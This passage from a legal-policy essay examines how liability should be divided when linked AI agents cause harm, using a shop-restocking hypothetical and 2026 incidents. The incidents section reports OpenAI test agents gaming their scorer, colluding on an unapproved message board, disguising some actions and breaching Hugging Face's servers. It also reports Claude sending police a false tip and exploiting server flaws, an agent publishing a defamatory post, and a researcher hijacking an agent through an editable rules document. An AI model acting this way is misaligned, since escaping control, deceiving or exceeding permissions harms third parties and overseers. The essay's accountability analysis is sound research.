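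These rules resemble the law of apparent authority, under which Dana could not bind the shop just by claiming to be its purchasing manager. Likewise, the orchestrator should have evidence from the manager before it accepts a sub-agent's claim that the manager has approved an order.

The resemblance to legal subagents is weaker when an AI sub-agent receives instructions. A legal subagent owes duties to both the appointing agent and the principal. If Lee's helper knew that the shop had set a $5,000 limit, the helper could not ignore it just because Lee said so. An AI sub-agent may be given only its orchestrator's instructions, with no mention of Dana or the shop. Following them then serves the shop only if the orchestrator has passed on the shop's wishes accurately. Including Dana's original instruction in every message to a sub-agent would help, although the outside company's own instructions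 might conflict with it.

Tomašev and colleagues come closer to agency law on responsibility for the result. They argue that an agent is accountable for its whole task, including any part it subcontracts, just as a legal agent answers to the principal for a subagent's conduct. If A gives a task to B and B gives part of it to C, A has a claim against B, and B against C. But when B is software, A's claim is useful only if a person or company is answerable for B.

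Because a user cannot be expected to check every agent in a long chain, they propose "liability firebreaks", set points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask a human for fresh authority. If the shop had placed a firebreak before the handover to the outside company, the orchestrator could have continued only if some company, perhaps its developer, had already agreed to cover the losses. Otherwise the fourth order would have waited until someone at the shop woke up and decided whether to involve the outside company.

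## What have real incidents shown about tracing who started the work?

AI agents caused several real incidents in 2026. When one company ran all the agents, people soon knew which company to hold accountable, though they argued about whether it was at fault. But a man harmed by an anonymous person's agent did not know whom to argue with.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company whose website lets people share AI models and data. OpenAI later invited in two staff members of the AI evaluation nonprofit METR and a colleague from another research group. The three spent six days on OpenAI's premises and published their findings as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

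OpenAI began the tests on July 7. They used ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to exploit a known flaw in a piece of target software. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant them to work in isolation. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible, and the agents that looked for ways to cheat were mostly those given these tasks. One of them set up a message board without OpenAI's approval. About 1,200 agents eventually used the board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

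The San Francisco broadcaster KQED points out that OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to break into another company's servers. METR found that the attack grew out of the agents' joint efforts to fool the program that scored their tests. The agents hoped Hugging Face's data would show how the scoring worked. Many recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined anyway, partly because they were generally inclined to help their peers.

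The agents also gave each other work. One agent, which METR calls PHASEONE[big], arrived about ten hours after the board began. It reasoned that it should "not own everything" and sent hundreds of assignments to others. During its active periods, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on. Of 30 agents METR sampled at random, nine had received work that originated with PHASEONE[big]. It also appointed recruiters, which persuaded agents with little budget left to try experiments that could ruin their own tasks.

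OpenAI ran both the agent that gave each assignment and the agent that received it, so every assignment traces back to OpenAI, however one interprets the agents' internal hierarchy. If the agents had been people, a court might have spent weeks establishing who had appointed whom. Under the Seventh Circuit's rule in *Hossfeld*, the telemarketing case, the chain would have failed at once, because nobody had authorised any of the agents to recruit another.

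Hugging Face detected and shut down the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing, according to KQED. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), citing Reuters, adds that someone had already alerted the FBI by the time OpenAI noticed. OpenAI announced on July 21 that its agents were responsible, so within two weeks of the first test, an outsider could learn which company had launched them.

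Tracing events from one agent to another took much longer. METR's team had records from about 1,300 agents, with so much text that they had to give most of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The agents on the board had chosen their own names, and the investigators thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the projects until their third visit, when they learned it was part of an agent's name. Some activity was missing from the records, and about 7% of the records contained actions that the agents had disguised, although every case METR saw was small. METR also does not know why a large group of agents stopped at the same moment around the start of July 12, which helped end the attack.

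If the agents had belonged to several companies, a court dividing the blame would have had to rely on incomplete evidence, some of it produced by the agents themselves.

### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, 2026. The defendants in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* are OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and up to 100 others whom the state has not yet identified. Plaintiffs in California routinely include such placeholders so they can add defendants later.

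Bonta refers to "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face" and rejects talk of "rogue" AI systems. He argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and chose to test them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI puts safeguards in the models it releases to the public, but he alleges it deliberately leaves them out of experimental ones.

This theory is about decisions people at OpenAI made before any agent misbehaved, so Bonta does not have to prove that someone told the agents to attack Hugging Face or establish which agent recruited which. The complaint therefore avoids securities law's "vanishing defendant" problem. AB 316, which rules out the defence that the AI acted autonomously, may also help him.

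Bonta alleges that OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, by misleading the public about its safety measures. He also sues for public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

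Bonta wants court orders that would make OpenAI change its practices, return improperly obtained money and give up any profits from the alleged violations. He also wants a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities, the penalties would total $400,000, which is little for a company of OpenAI's size. A court might count violations differently, for example by the number of customers a false statement misled, and reach a far larger total. The orders could still affect OpenAI more than the penalties, and they depend as much on who can prevent further attacks as on who started the earlier one.

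The main dispute will probably be whether OpenAI should have expected the attack. METR, describing OpenAI's account, writes that agents had used unsanctioned message boards in training since May and that a model first gained administrator access to one of the company's internal systems on June 26, both before the tests that led to the attack. Bonta alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. Ignoring a warning is more blameworthy than missing one, so the state's case would be stronger if it could show that somebody at OpenAI had read the evidence. METR's report does not settle this, because OpenAI and the investigators had agreed to leave the quality of the company's safeguards out of the investigation.

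OpenAI does not deny that the agents were its own. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said California's lawsuit appears to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). He said the company takes the problem seriously, has published detailed reports and has strengthened its safeguards.

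If no lab has found a reliable way to contain its agents, OpenAI can argue that it met its industry's standard. But if every lab knew about the danger, it is harder for OpenAI to call the attack a surprise, and Bonta can answer that a company should not run a test it can't run safely.

The case is at an early stage, and the court has not ruled on any of Bonta's allegations. He used a November 22 newsletter to explain why he had sued, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Alabama's attorney general opened a separate investigation in August.

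### A false tip to the police

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" in the area, although the website gave no description of a suspect.

An automated test had told the model to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then perform them, and no person had chosen the website or the message. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of the instructions, which barred the model from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions".

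This case is closer to Dana's schedule than the attack on Hugging Face is. Somebody at Anthropic wrote a general instruction, software picked the occasion, and the model decided what to do. The author had thought about several kinds of harm but left one out, just as Dana set a limit for each order but didn't mention sub-agents. Anthropic had set the model to work on real websites, whether the model disobeyed an instruction or followed an incomplete one. The model arguably exceeded its instructions, since Anthropic plainly would not have wanted it to lie to the police.

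The police did not trace the tip. Their system marked it as spam, so it never reached the staff who assess tips. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, alerted the police on October 7 and met them the next day. Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and another nine to report it. The police called the delay "unacceptable" and said that their own safeguards had limited the effect but did not make the incident less serious.

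Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, 2026, also covers cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw on a server or worked around a restriction to reach data. Some involved websites of federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic told each agency and briefed the White House, but did not name the organisations publicly, partly at their request. It described the real-world impact as minimal.

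Anthropic accepted that its model had sent the tip, stopped the test and switched off internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked. Once Anthropic had come forward, nobody disputed who was behind the tip. Before that, only Anthropic was likely to find out, and if it had searched its records less thoroughly, the message might still have been taken for spam.

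A company can miss incidents when it searches its own records. Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. That search overlooked some records, and in August the company found a fourth incident, from January, while gathering material for METR. It then scanned about 481 million records, including sub-agents' logs, and found no others as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

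An outside partner had built the tests in those four incidents, in which Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, although a misconfiguration had connected it. A victim could fairly start with Anthropic, whose model did the damage, but might also have a claim against the partner, depending on who was responsible for the configuration. That dispute would begin to resemble the one over the fourth sub-agent in the stock example, although Anthropic could easily identify both organisations.

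### Agents that set each other off

Unlike OpenAI's agents, which all belonged to one company, the agents in the February 2026 study *Agents of Chaos* answered to different people. The researchers gave a small group of agents their own email accounts, long-term memory, a shared chat server and the ability to run commands on a computer. For two weeks, 20 researchers interacted with the agents, sometimes as ordinary users and sometimes trying to make them misbehave. Each agent had an owner, but other people and agents could also send it messages.

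In one case, a researcher asked two agents to reply to each other's messages, though the researcher owned neither. The agents kept replying for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. Agents also turned short requests into background jobs with no end date. The person who made such a request might have forgotten it by the next day, while the owner kept paying for the computing.

It is hard to name one person who started the nine-day exchange. The researcher caused it but had no authority over either agent. The owners had the power to stop it but may not have known about it. Each agent's latest message was a reply to the other's. The exchange cost little, but if the agents had been ordering goods from each other, their owners might have disagreed about who had to pay.

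In another case, a researcher persuaded an agent to adopt a set of rules that it kept in an online document. The researcher kept edit access and later added instructions that led the agent to try to shut down other agents and to remove people from the chat server. The agent also shared the document with another agent unprompted. The first agent's owner had set it up, and the actions came from that agent's account, so a log of them would point to the owner. An investigator would need the document's editing history to find the researcher.

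These are selected cases from an experiment in which people were trying to cause trouble, so they do not measure how often agents trigger each other in ordinary use. They do show that an agent's owner and the person who set off a particular action can be strangers. The researchers also knew who all the participants were, an advantage most victims lack.

### An operator whom nobody could name

In February 2026, an AI agent calling itself MJ Rathbun proposed a code change on GitHub to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, rejected the change because the project required a human to take part in contributions and had reserved this task for newcomers. The agent then published a blog post that named him in the title and accused him of prejudice and insecurity.

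The agent Shambaugh described in his post *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* ran on OpenClaw, free software that people can install on their own computers. He wrote that whoever deploys such an agent is responsible for it in theory, but that in practice he could not find out whose computer it was on. The GitHub account and the blog were both under the agent's invented name, "MJ Rathbun".

Shambaugh found from its public activity that the agent had worked day and night for 59 hours and had published the attack about eight hours in. This suggested that software was running the account, though a person could still have told it to write the post. The activity did not help him identify any such person.

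The operator contacted Shambaugh about a week after the attack but remained anonymous. The operator described the agent as a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. The operator had told it to create timed reminders for finding projects, proposing changes and answering comments, then gave it little guidance. The operator denied telling it to attack Shambaugh or reading the post before it appeared, and apologised if the experiment had harmed him.

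The operator also shared the agent's personality file, which told it to have strong opinions and included the line "Don't stand down". The operator was unsure how some of the lines got there, but suspected that the agent had picked them up after the operator connected it to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. If so, the person who started the agent had not written all of the instructions it was following, and could not say who had.

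Nobody could check most of this. An operator who had ordered the attack would have had good reason to deny it, and Shambaugh had no access to the private messages between the operator and the agent. The companies that supplied the AI models could not easily have checked it either, because the operator had switched between models from several providers and no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

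To sue for defamation, Shambaugh would have needed to identify a defendant. American courts sometimes let a claimant sue an unnamed person and then demand records from websites and internet companies, but this costs money and may lead only to a false name or a rented computer. Proposals to register AI agents or require logs are partly a response to this problem. Even if he had learned the operator's name, he would have had to show that the operator was at fault for a post the operator claimed not to have read.

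The operator could have ended the uncertainty at any time, but kept the agent running for six days after the attack. OpenAI and Anthropic could less easily stay anonymous, because they have offices, employees and regulators, and Hugging Face could telephone OpenAI. An individual with a rented machine has none of these, and loses less if the agent harms someone.

### A program that spread further than its author meant

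An American court has dealt with a comparable release. In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the early internet. He wanted to show that the network's security was poor. He released it from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to hide that it came from Cornell, but *The New York Times* named him within days.

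Morris had tried to keep the program from doing harm. Before copying itself to a computer, it checked whether a copy was already there. Because he feared that people would defeat the program with false answers, he made it copy itself anyway one time in seven. He underestimated how often the copies would check the same machine, and computers around the country slowed down or crashed. When he realised what was happening, he and a friend sent out an anonymous message explaining how to stop the program, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late. Dealing with the program cost each affected site between $200 and more than $53,000.

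Prosecutors charged Morris under a federal law against intentionally accessing certain computers without authorisation and thereby causing a loss of at least $1,000. He argued that they had to prove he intended the damage as well as the access. The Second Circuit disagreed in *United States v. Morris* (1991) and upheld his conviction. It read "intentionally" as applying only to the access, partly because an earlier version of the law had repeated the state-of-mind requirement before the part about damage, and Congress had removed that repetition. He was sentenced to three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

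The judges therefore considered whether Morris intended to release the program, not whether he intended each copy. This reasoning is useful when someone starts one AI agent and it unexpectedly leads to a thousand. If the release was itself wrongful, the program's unexpected spread does not excuse the person who released it.

But the reasoning in *Morris* requires a wrongful intention at the start. Morris meant his program to enter computers that he had no permission to use in that way. OpenAI meant its agents to attack test software, and there is no evidence that anyone there wanted them to enter Hugging Face's servers. The operator of the agent in the Matplotlib case wanted it to write code. A prosecutor who relied on *Morris* in either case would have to find an unlawful intention behind an instruction that looks lawful. Congress has since divided the offence into separate offences for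 intentional damage, reckless damage and damage that simply results from intentional unauthorised access, but all three still require some intentional or knowing act by a person.

Dana's instruction to restock the shelves was lawful too. Neither Dana nor the shop meant anyone to enter the wholesaler's system without permission, so *Morris* would not make either of them guilty of a crime for the records the fourth sub-agent corrupted there. The wholesaler's civil claim would depend first on whether it could identify the outside company. If that company had an account with the wholesaler, the two would probably argue about carelessness, as California and OpenAI are doing. If the sub-agent instead belonged to someone as hard to find as MJ Rathbun's operator, the wholesaler might well sue the shop, because it could identify no one else.

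## How should liability be divided when several companies' agents are linked?

Srinivasan describes a case in which an agent built by company X hands part of a task to an agent built by company Y, which calls one built by company Z. No person chooses the combination, and the harm comes from how the agents interact. In the attack on Hugging Face, by contrast, one company ran every agent, so nobody had to divide the blame between companies.

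This could happen in the stock example if the outside company's sub-agent called an agent from a third firm, a data company, to enter the shop's order in the wholesaler's system. Suppose the sub-agent drops the zeros at the start of the shop's customer number, which causes no trouble in the outside company's own systems. The data company's agent mistakes the shorter number for a new format and rewrites all the wholesaler's customer numbers to match. Some customers now share a number, and repairing the records costs $60,000. The data company says it should have received the full number, while the outside company says nobody asked the data company to change the other numbers.

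### Where the usual doctrines strain

Under the component-parts doctrine in US product liability law, a company that supplies a part for another company's product is generally liable only if the part itself was defective, or if the supplier took a substantial role in fitting it into the product and this made the product defective. The company that assembles the product is liable for defects in the product as a whole.

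Srinivasan points out that this doctrine assumes fixed parts that somebody chose in advance. The orchestrator's developer looks most like the assembler, but it never specified the outside company's sub-agent or the data company's agent. One could argue that the developer is still liable for its own product because it designed the selection process, and linking agents without checking whether they use the same number format is a design defect. That would not establish whether the other two companies supplied defective parts. Product liability also generally excludes purely financial losses, so the shop probably could not use it to recover the $15,000 it spent on unwanted stock.

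Srinivasan says employer liability fails because it requires a principal who authorised the agent's specific actions. This overstates the requirement, since an employer can be liable for a delivery driver's careless turn without authorising it. Under § 7.07 of the Restatement, the right to control how the employee works matters more. But employer liability still doesn't help the wholesaler, because no company had the right to control all three agents, and none of the agents was an employee.

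The wholesaler could instead sue the companies as joint tortfeasors, parties whose separate wrongs combine to cause one harm. It would then need evidence of what each company contributed. If the outside company kept no record of the number it sent, the wholesaler might not be able to prove which agent dropped the zeros.

### The borrowed worker

Under the "borrowed servant" rule, when one business lends a worker to another, the business that had the right to control the worker at the time is liable for the worker's carelessness. In *Standard Oil v. Anderson* (1909), Standard Oil supplied a winch and its operator to a contractor that was loading a ship. The operator lowered a load at the wrong moment and injured one of the contractor's workers. The contractor's staff had been signalling when to hoist and lower, but the US Supreme Court treated the signals as coordination, not orders. It held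 Standard Oil liable because the company hired and paid the operator and could dismiss him.

The orchestrator's message to the outside company's sub-agent resembles one of those signals. It described what the shop needed but not how to place the order. By analogy, the sub-agent was still the outside company's worker, and the data company would be liable for its own agent. The result might change if the outside company rented the shop an agent that ran on the shop's account and under its settings, and that the shop could stop at any time.

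This rule works fairly well for the original stock example, in which one sub-agent did the damage, although no person lent or borrowed the software. It works less well with three companies, because it decides which employer is liable for a careless worker, whereas the outside company and the data company disagree about which agent was at fault.

A court can sometimes hold two employers liable for the same worker's actions. In *Viasystems v Thermal Transfer* (2005), a fitter's assistant damaged a sprinkler and flooded a factory while two companies' staff were supervising him. The English Court of Appeal held both companies vicariously liable and divided the loss equally, because both had been entitled to control his work. A court might reason similarly about a sub-agent whose limits two companies had set together.

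### What California and Europe have settled

California's AB 316 bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from using the defence that the AI acted autonomously. In the three-company version, the shop is a user and the other three companies are developers, so none of the four can escape liability just by blaming the software.

The statute does not make any of them liable. A defendant can still dispute that it caused the harm or could have foreseen it, and can present evidence that someone else was at fault. The outside company cannot argue that its sub-agent acted on its own, but it can argue that the data company was careless to let an agent rewrite a customer's records. With four possible defendants, arguments about who else was at fault are likely to take up most of the trial.

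The European Union's AI Act assigns duties by role. Besides deployers, it covers providers, which develop an AI system, or have someone develop it, and put it on the market under their own name. Blycha and colleagues note that a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider.

These roles fit a single product better than a chain of agents. The outside company is the provider of its sub-agent, but either the shop or the outside company might be the deployer. According to Srinivasan, a deployer may not know which agents its own agent has called. The Act's heaviest duties apply only to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and an agent that restocks a shop would probably not be one. Breaking the Act can lead to a fine, but the Act does not give the wholesaler a right to damages. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on claims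 for AI harm in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and provides compensation by making the manufacturer liable for a defect without proof of carelessness. Member states must apply it to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the claimant can recover the full amount from any of them. A court can order a defendant to disclose evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the defendant refuses.

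The directive also partly addresses components added to a product later. The main product's manufacturer can be liable for a defective component within its control, including one that another company connected with the manufacturer's authorisation or consent. The orchestrator's developer arguably consented to the outside company's sub-agent by designing software that searches for such agents. The developer could reply that consenting to a search does not mean consenting to every result, and the directive does not clearly settle this.

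The wholesaler cannot rely on the directive, however. Only individuals can claim under it, and it excludes the corruption of data used for professional purposes. If the same chain of agents had destroyed someone's family photographs, that person might have been able to claim the cost of restoring them.

### Guidance and warnings from governments

Singapore launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. Srinivasan calls it the first government framework specifically for AI agents. It advises organisations to limit an agent's powers before deploying it and to keep people accountable for what it does. The framework is voluntary and does not divide liability, but a court might consider it when deciding what a careful company would have done.

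The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 and made agent identity one of its research priorities. Its concept paper describes how existing identity standards could work for AI agents. Better identity standards could show the wholesaler which company's agent had changed its records, but not whether that company had done anything wrong.

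The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, has been more direct about responsibility. At a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, its chair, Andrew Ferguson, criticised companies for describing AI agents as if they were people in order to avoid liability, Zweifel-Keegan reports in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*. Ferguson said that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" He thought the FTC should use its existing powers before Congress considers new ones.

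Ferguson's comparison is persuasive when someone gave the tool an order. It is less helpful for the data company's agent, because the instruction came from another company's software. Ferguson's reasoning points first to whoever used the agent, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's remarks suggest starting with whoever made it. Bessent told Congress in September that safety depends on "creators" being liable "for what they build and generate", according to *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026).

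Ferguson also said that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan infers that companies will need permanent records of who authorised a task, what permissions they gave and what limits applied. This is a prediction about how to survive an FTC investigation, and the FTC has not adopted it as a rule. An investigation also would not decide how much each company owes the wholesaler.

Legal experts doubt that existing law is enough. Gabriel Weil, a law professor quoted by Stanciuc, warns that current law might leave nobody liable if an agent does something that would be criminal for a person. Rossini's *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (2026) also finds important gaps, especially for the companies that develop AI models.

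### Starting with the orchestrator's developer

Srinivasan suggests that legislators extending AB 316 could presume the orchestrator's developer primarily responsible unless it proves otherwise. The best reason for this rule is that the developer decides how the orchestrator chooses its partners. The developer could have it accept only agents whose suppliers keep records, carry insurance and agree to share losses. Lee's description of developers as "shadow principals" offers some support, since the developer influences the chain in ways the shop cannot see. The rule would also put the burden of proof on a company with power over the process, as the Ninth Circuit does with a control person.

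The main objection is that the developer may know very little about what went wrong. It would need the other companies' logs to rebut the presumption, and those companies would have reason to withhold them. The developer might respond by letting its orchestrator call only the developer's own agents. That would reduce the developer's risk, but it would shut out smaller suppliers and leave the shop with less choice.

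The presumption fits the extra orders better than the corrupted records. The orchestrator turned one order into four, and its developer could have included a shared spending limit. The records changed two steps later. If the orchestrator's developer could show that the other two agents had mishandled a correct customer number, it would probably rebut the presumption, and the wholesaler would have to pursue those agents' developers.

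### Sharing the loss

Srinivasan's other options are joint and several liability, and proportional liability, under which each company pays only its own share. The difference matters most when one company cannot pay.

Suppose a court assigns 50% of the wholesaler's $60,000 loss to the outside company, 30% to the data company and 20% to the orchestrator's developer, but the outside company is insolvent. Under proportional liability, the wholesaler recovers $18,000 from the data company and $12,000 from the developer, and loses the remaining $30,000.

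Under joint and several liability, the claimant can recover all $60,000 from the data company. The data company can then claim $12,000 from the developer for its 20% share of the fault, which leaves the data company paying $48,000 for a loss that was 30% its fault. Some US states reduce this burden by dividing the insolvent defendant's share among the solvent defendants in proportion to their fault. The data company would then pay $36,000 and the developer $24,000.

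The argument for joint liability is that each company chose to connect its agent to others, while the wholesaler chose none of them. The data company can reply that it did not choose the outside company either and had no chance to check its finances. Under joint liability, it might refuse to work with small or unfamiliar firms. Proportional liability avoids that problem but leaves more of the loss with the wholesaler, which had the least opportunity to prevent it.

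Courts would need some basis for the percentages. Blycha and colleagues describe Kolt's proposal to consider how well each party could have prevented the harm and what resources it has to repair it. These two tests can conflict. The outside company could most easily have kept the zeros, but the orchestrator's developer might have far more money.

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), a model bill that the nonprofit wrote for US states, offers a more detailed version of joint liability. Developers, distributors and deployers of a defective frontier model would be jointly and severally liable for harm that their own conduct helped to cause. To divide the bill between them, a court would consider:

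- how far each company's contribution caused the harm
- how far its decisions contributed to the defect
- what information it had about the model's behaviour and risks
- how close its actions were to the harm, in time and in function.

The bill would void contract terms that make other companies cover a frontier developer's liability. It would also discourage token safeguards, because a model could still be found defective despite having a control that people could not realistically use, such as a stop button that nobody at the shop could reach at 02:00.

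But the bill's definition of a "value chain" follows a single model from its developer to its deployers. The orchestrator, the sub-agent and the data company's agent might run on three different models, so there could be three value chains for one harm. The bill also covers only highly capable models, and excludes those built for a single task in a restricted setting. If the bill didn't cover the data company's model, the wholesaler would have to sue that company under other law. Even for the models it covers, the bill requires a defect, and each developer could argue that its model worked properly until it interacted with the others.

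### Strict liability for the deployer

Blycha and colleagues write that it is an open question in law whether the person or company deploying an AI agent should be strictly liable, that is, liable without proof of fault. They also ask this about the person responsible for an orchestrator and the many agents under it. In the stock example, that person would most naturally be the shop.

Strict liability would remove the advantage of failing to monitor an agent. Blycha and colleagues cite Kolt, who warns that if liability depends on control, a business can escape it by failing to control its agent. A strictly liable shop would have to pay whether or not anyone had read the logs, so it would have good reason to read them. The wholesaler would also avoid a trial over what each company should have foreseen.

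The objection is that the shop can do little about the danger, because it cannot test the data company's agent and did not know that the agent would take part. Insurance could spread the cost, but an insurer would struggle to set a price without knowing which agents the orchestrator might call. Blycha and colleagues therefore warn that strict liability could discourage businesses from using agents unless they can better manage and insure the risk. The rule would also revive the dispute about who is using the fourth sub-agent, since the shop could argue that the outside company deployed it.

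Several US proposals put strict liability on developers instead. Stanciuc reports that a draft bill from Representative Lori Trahan would hold developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. Her "CLAIM Act" would make it easier for third parties to sue, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, which would not include $60,000 of damaged records. In its summary of the case for that bill, the Future of Life Institute (2026) argues that victims cannot prove carelessness when the evidence is inside a developer's laboratory. The wholesaler has the same difficulty proving carelessness, on a smaller scale.

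The AI LEAD Act, another federal bill, combines the two approaches. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, developers would be liable for defects, while deployers could be liable if they substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it. The shop did neither, but Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* notes that a deployer might also be held liable in place of a developer that was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, and could then seek reimbursement from it. If the outside company had gone bankrupt, the shop might have to pay the wholesaler and recover very little from the company.

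A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would extend civil and criminal liability to both operators and developers of AI agents, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). The bill concerns hacking incidents, so it would probably not cover an agent that had permission to enter an order and damaged the records by mistake.

### Finding the step where the task went off course

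Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, would decide liability by examining how the user and the agent interacted. The paper draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued that people act together when their plans depend on each other and they adjust to what the others do. An AI agent can appear to share a plan with its user without doing so. Yao argues that courts should look for the point where the agent's work departed from what the user had agreed to.

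The legal starting point is an older rule on "concerted action" in § 876 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts. Under this rule, a person can be liable for joining with another in a wrongful plan, for knowingly giving substantial help to someone else's wrong, or for substantially helping to bring about a wrongful result while breaching a duty of their own. The companies in the stock example had no common plan, because they did not know they were working together. The third ground might apply if each had also been careless.

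To classify a harmful step, Yao would have a court put four questions to the log:

1. Did a person set an overall goal?
2. Does a series of smaller goals or actions connect that goal to the harmful step?
3. Was the step within the agent's stated abilities and permissions?
4. Did the agent take a high-risk step without confirmation, such as one that was irreversible or affected a third party?

If the agent used an unauthorised method to pursue the user's goal, Yao compares the user to someone who hires an independent contractor. The user is generally not liable for the agent's methods, and responsibility moves to the developer or deployer that gave the agent too much freedom. If the agent replaced the user's goal with another, Yao calls this a "frolic" and would make the developer strictly liable for a defective design.

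One of Yao's examples resembles Dana's nightly order. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He said he could not pay, but eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Yao considers the sponsorship an unauthorised method of pursuing an authorised goal. The agent's developer or deployer could therefore be liable for letting it make such a commitment without a spending cap or a request for confirmation.

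The same reasoning would help the shop. Dana set the goal of restocking, and the log links it to all four orders and to the changed records. But Dana did not authorise $20,000 of spending or any change to other customers' numbers. The orchestrator's developer should probably have required confirmation before the total passed $5,000, and the data company should probably have required it before its agent rewrote the records. The shop might still bear part of the loss if it knowingly let the agent work without approval, because Yao treats that choice as possible evidence of the user's negligence.

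The approach gives courts specific features to look for, such as a missing confirmation step, without requiring them to understand the AI model's internal workings. But it focuses on one user and one agent, and Yao says little about chains of agents except that they will complicate the evidence. In the three-company version, the task went off course between two agents, and each company's log might show only its own side of the exchange. Under the contractor comparison, a user could also benefit from supervising less, although the paper's treatment of autonomous settings reduces that risk. Yao also acknowledges that people may get used to approving requests without reading them.

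The table assumes that legislators or courts adopted each rule and that the wholesaler could prove the facts. The shop would still owe its suppliers for any binding orders, because these rules do not change its contracts. The third column therefore shows who would ultimately bear the cost of the extra stock.

| Rule | $60,000 of corrupted records | $15,000 of extra stock | If the outside company is insolvent |
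|---|---|---|---|
| **Presumption against the orchestrator's developer** | The developer, unless it shows that others were responsible | The developer, unless it shows that the shop's settings were responsible | The wholesaler may lose the outside company's share if the developer rebuts the presumption |
| **Joint and several liability** | Any company at fault, for the full amount | The shop can recover from any company at fault, less its own share | The other companies at fault cover the missing share |
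| **Proportional liability** | Each company at fault, for its share | The same | The wholesaler loses the missing share |
| **Strict liability for the deployer** | The shop, if a court considers it the deployer of the whole chain | The shop | The shop still pays the wholesaler |
| **Yao's approach** | Probably the data company, perhaps with the outside company | Mostly the orchestrator's developer | The wholesaler may lose any share assigned to the outside company |

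### Recording every handoff

Most of these rules depend on evidence that the wholesaler may not have. Srinivasan would therefore require a log entry whenever one agent passes work to another, recording which agent acted, who built it, what instructions it received and what it produced. Companies would not have to invent a format, because OpenTelemetry, a project that sets common formats for recording what software does, has published conventions for AI agents.

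In the three-company version, such a log would show whether the customer number still had its zeros when it left the outside company, which might quickly settle the main dispute. A log limited to identities and permissions, like many proposed delegation tokens, would not contain the number.

The main objection is that the companies keeping the logs are also the likely defendants. A company could record too little or lose a damaging entry. Yao would let courts treat missing or selective logs as evidence of a defective design, or shift the burden of proof to the company that controlled them. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would require frontier developers to keep records for at least six years and would let a court draw conclusions against a developer that failed to produce them. These rules would give companies a reason to keep good records, but a small data company that the bill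 doesn't cover might still keep none.

Detailed logs also contain prices, customer details and other confidential information. Companies may resist sharing them with a competitor's agent, and storing more personal data creates further risks. As a compromise, each company could keep its own entries and release them only under a court order. Even a perfect log would not determine who pays, because it could show that the outside company dropped the zeros without showing that a careful company would have kept them.

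### A register of AI agents

Blycha and colleagues go further and propose a register linking every AI agent that does consequential work to an identified person or company. They compare this with the registration of companies, vehicles and ships. Registering a car helps an injured cyclist find the owner, even though it does not prevent crashes. Under their proposal, other businesses' systems would reject unregistered agents.

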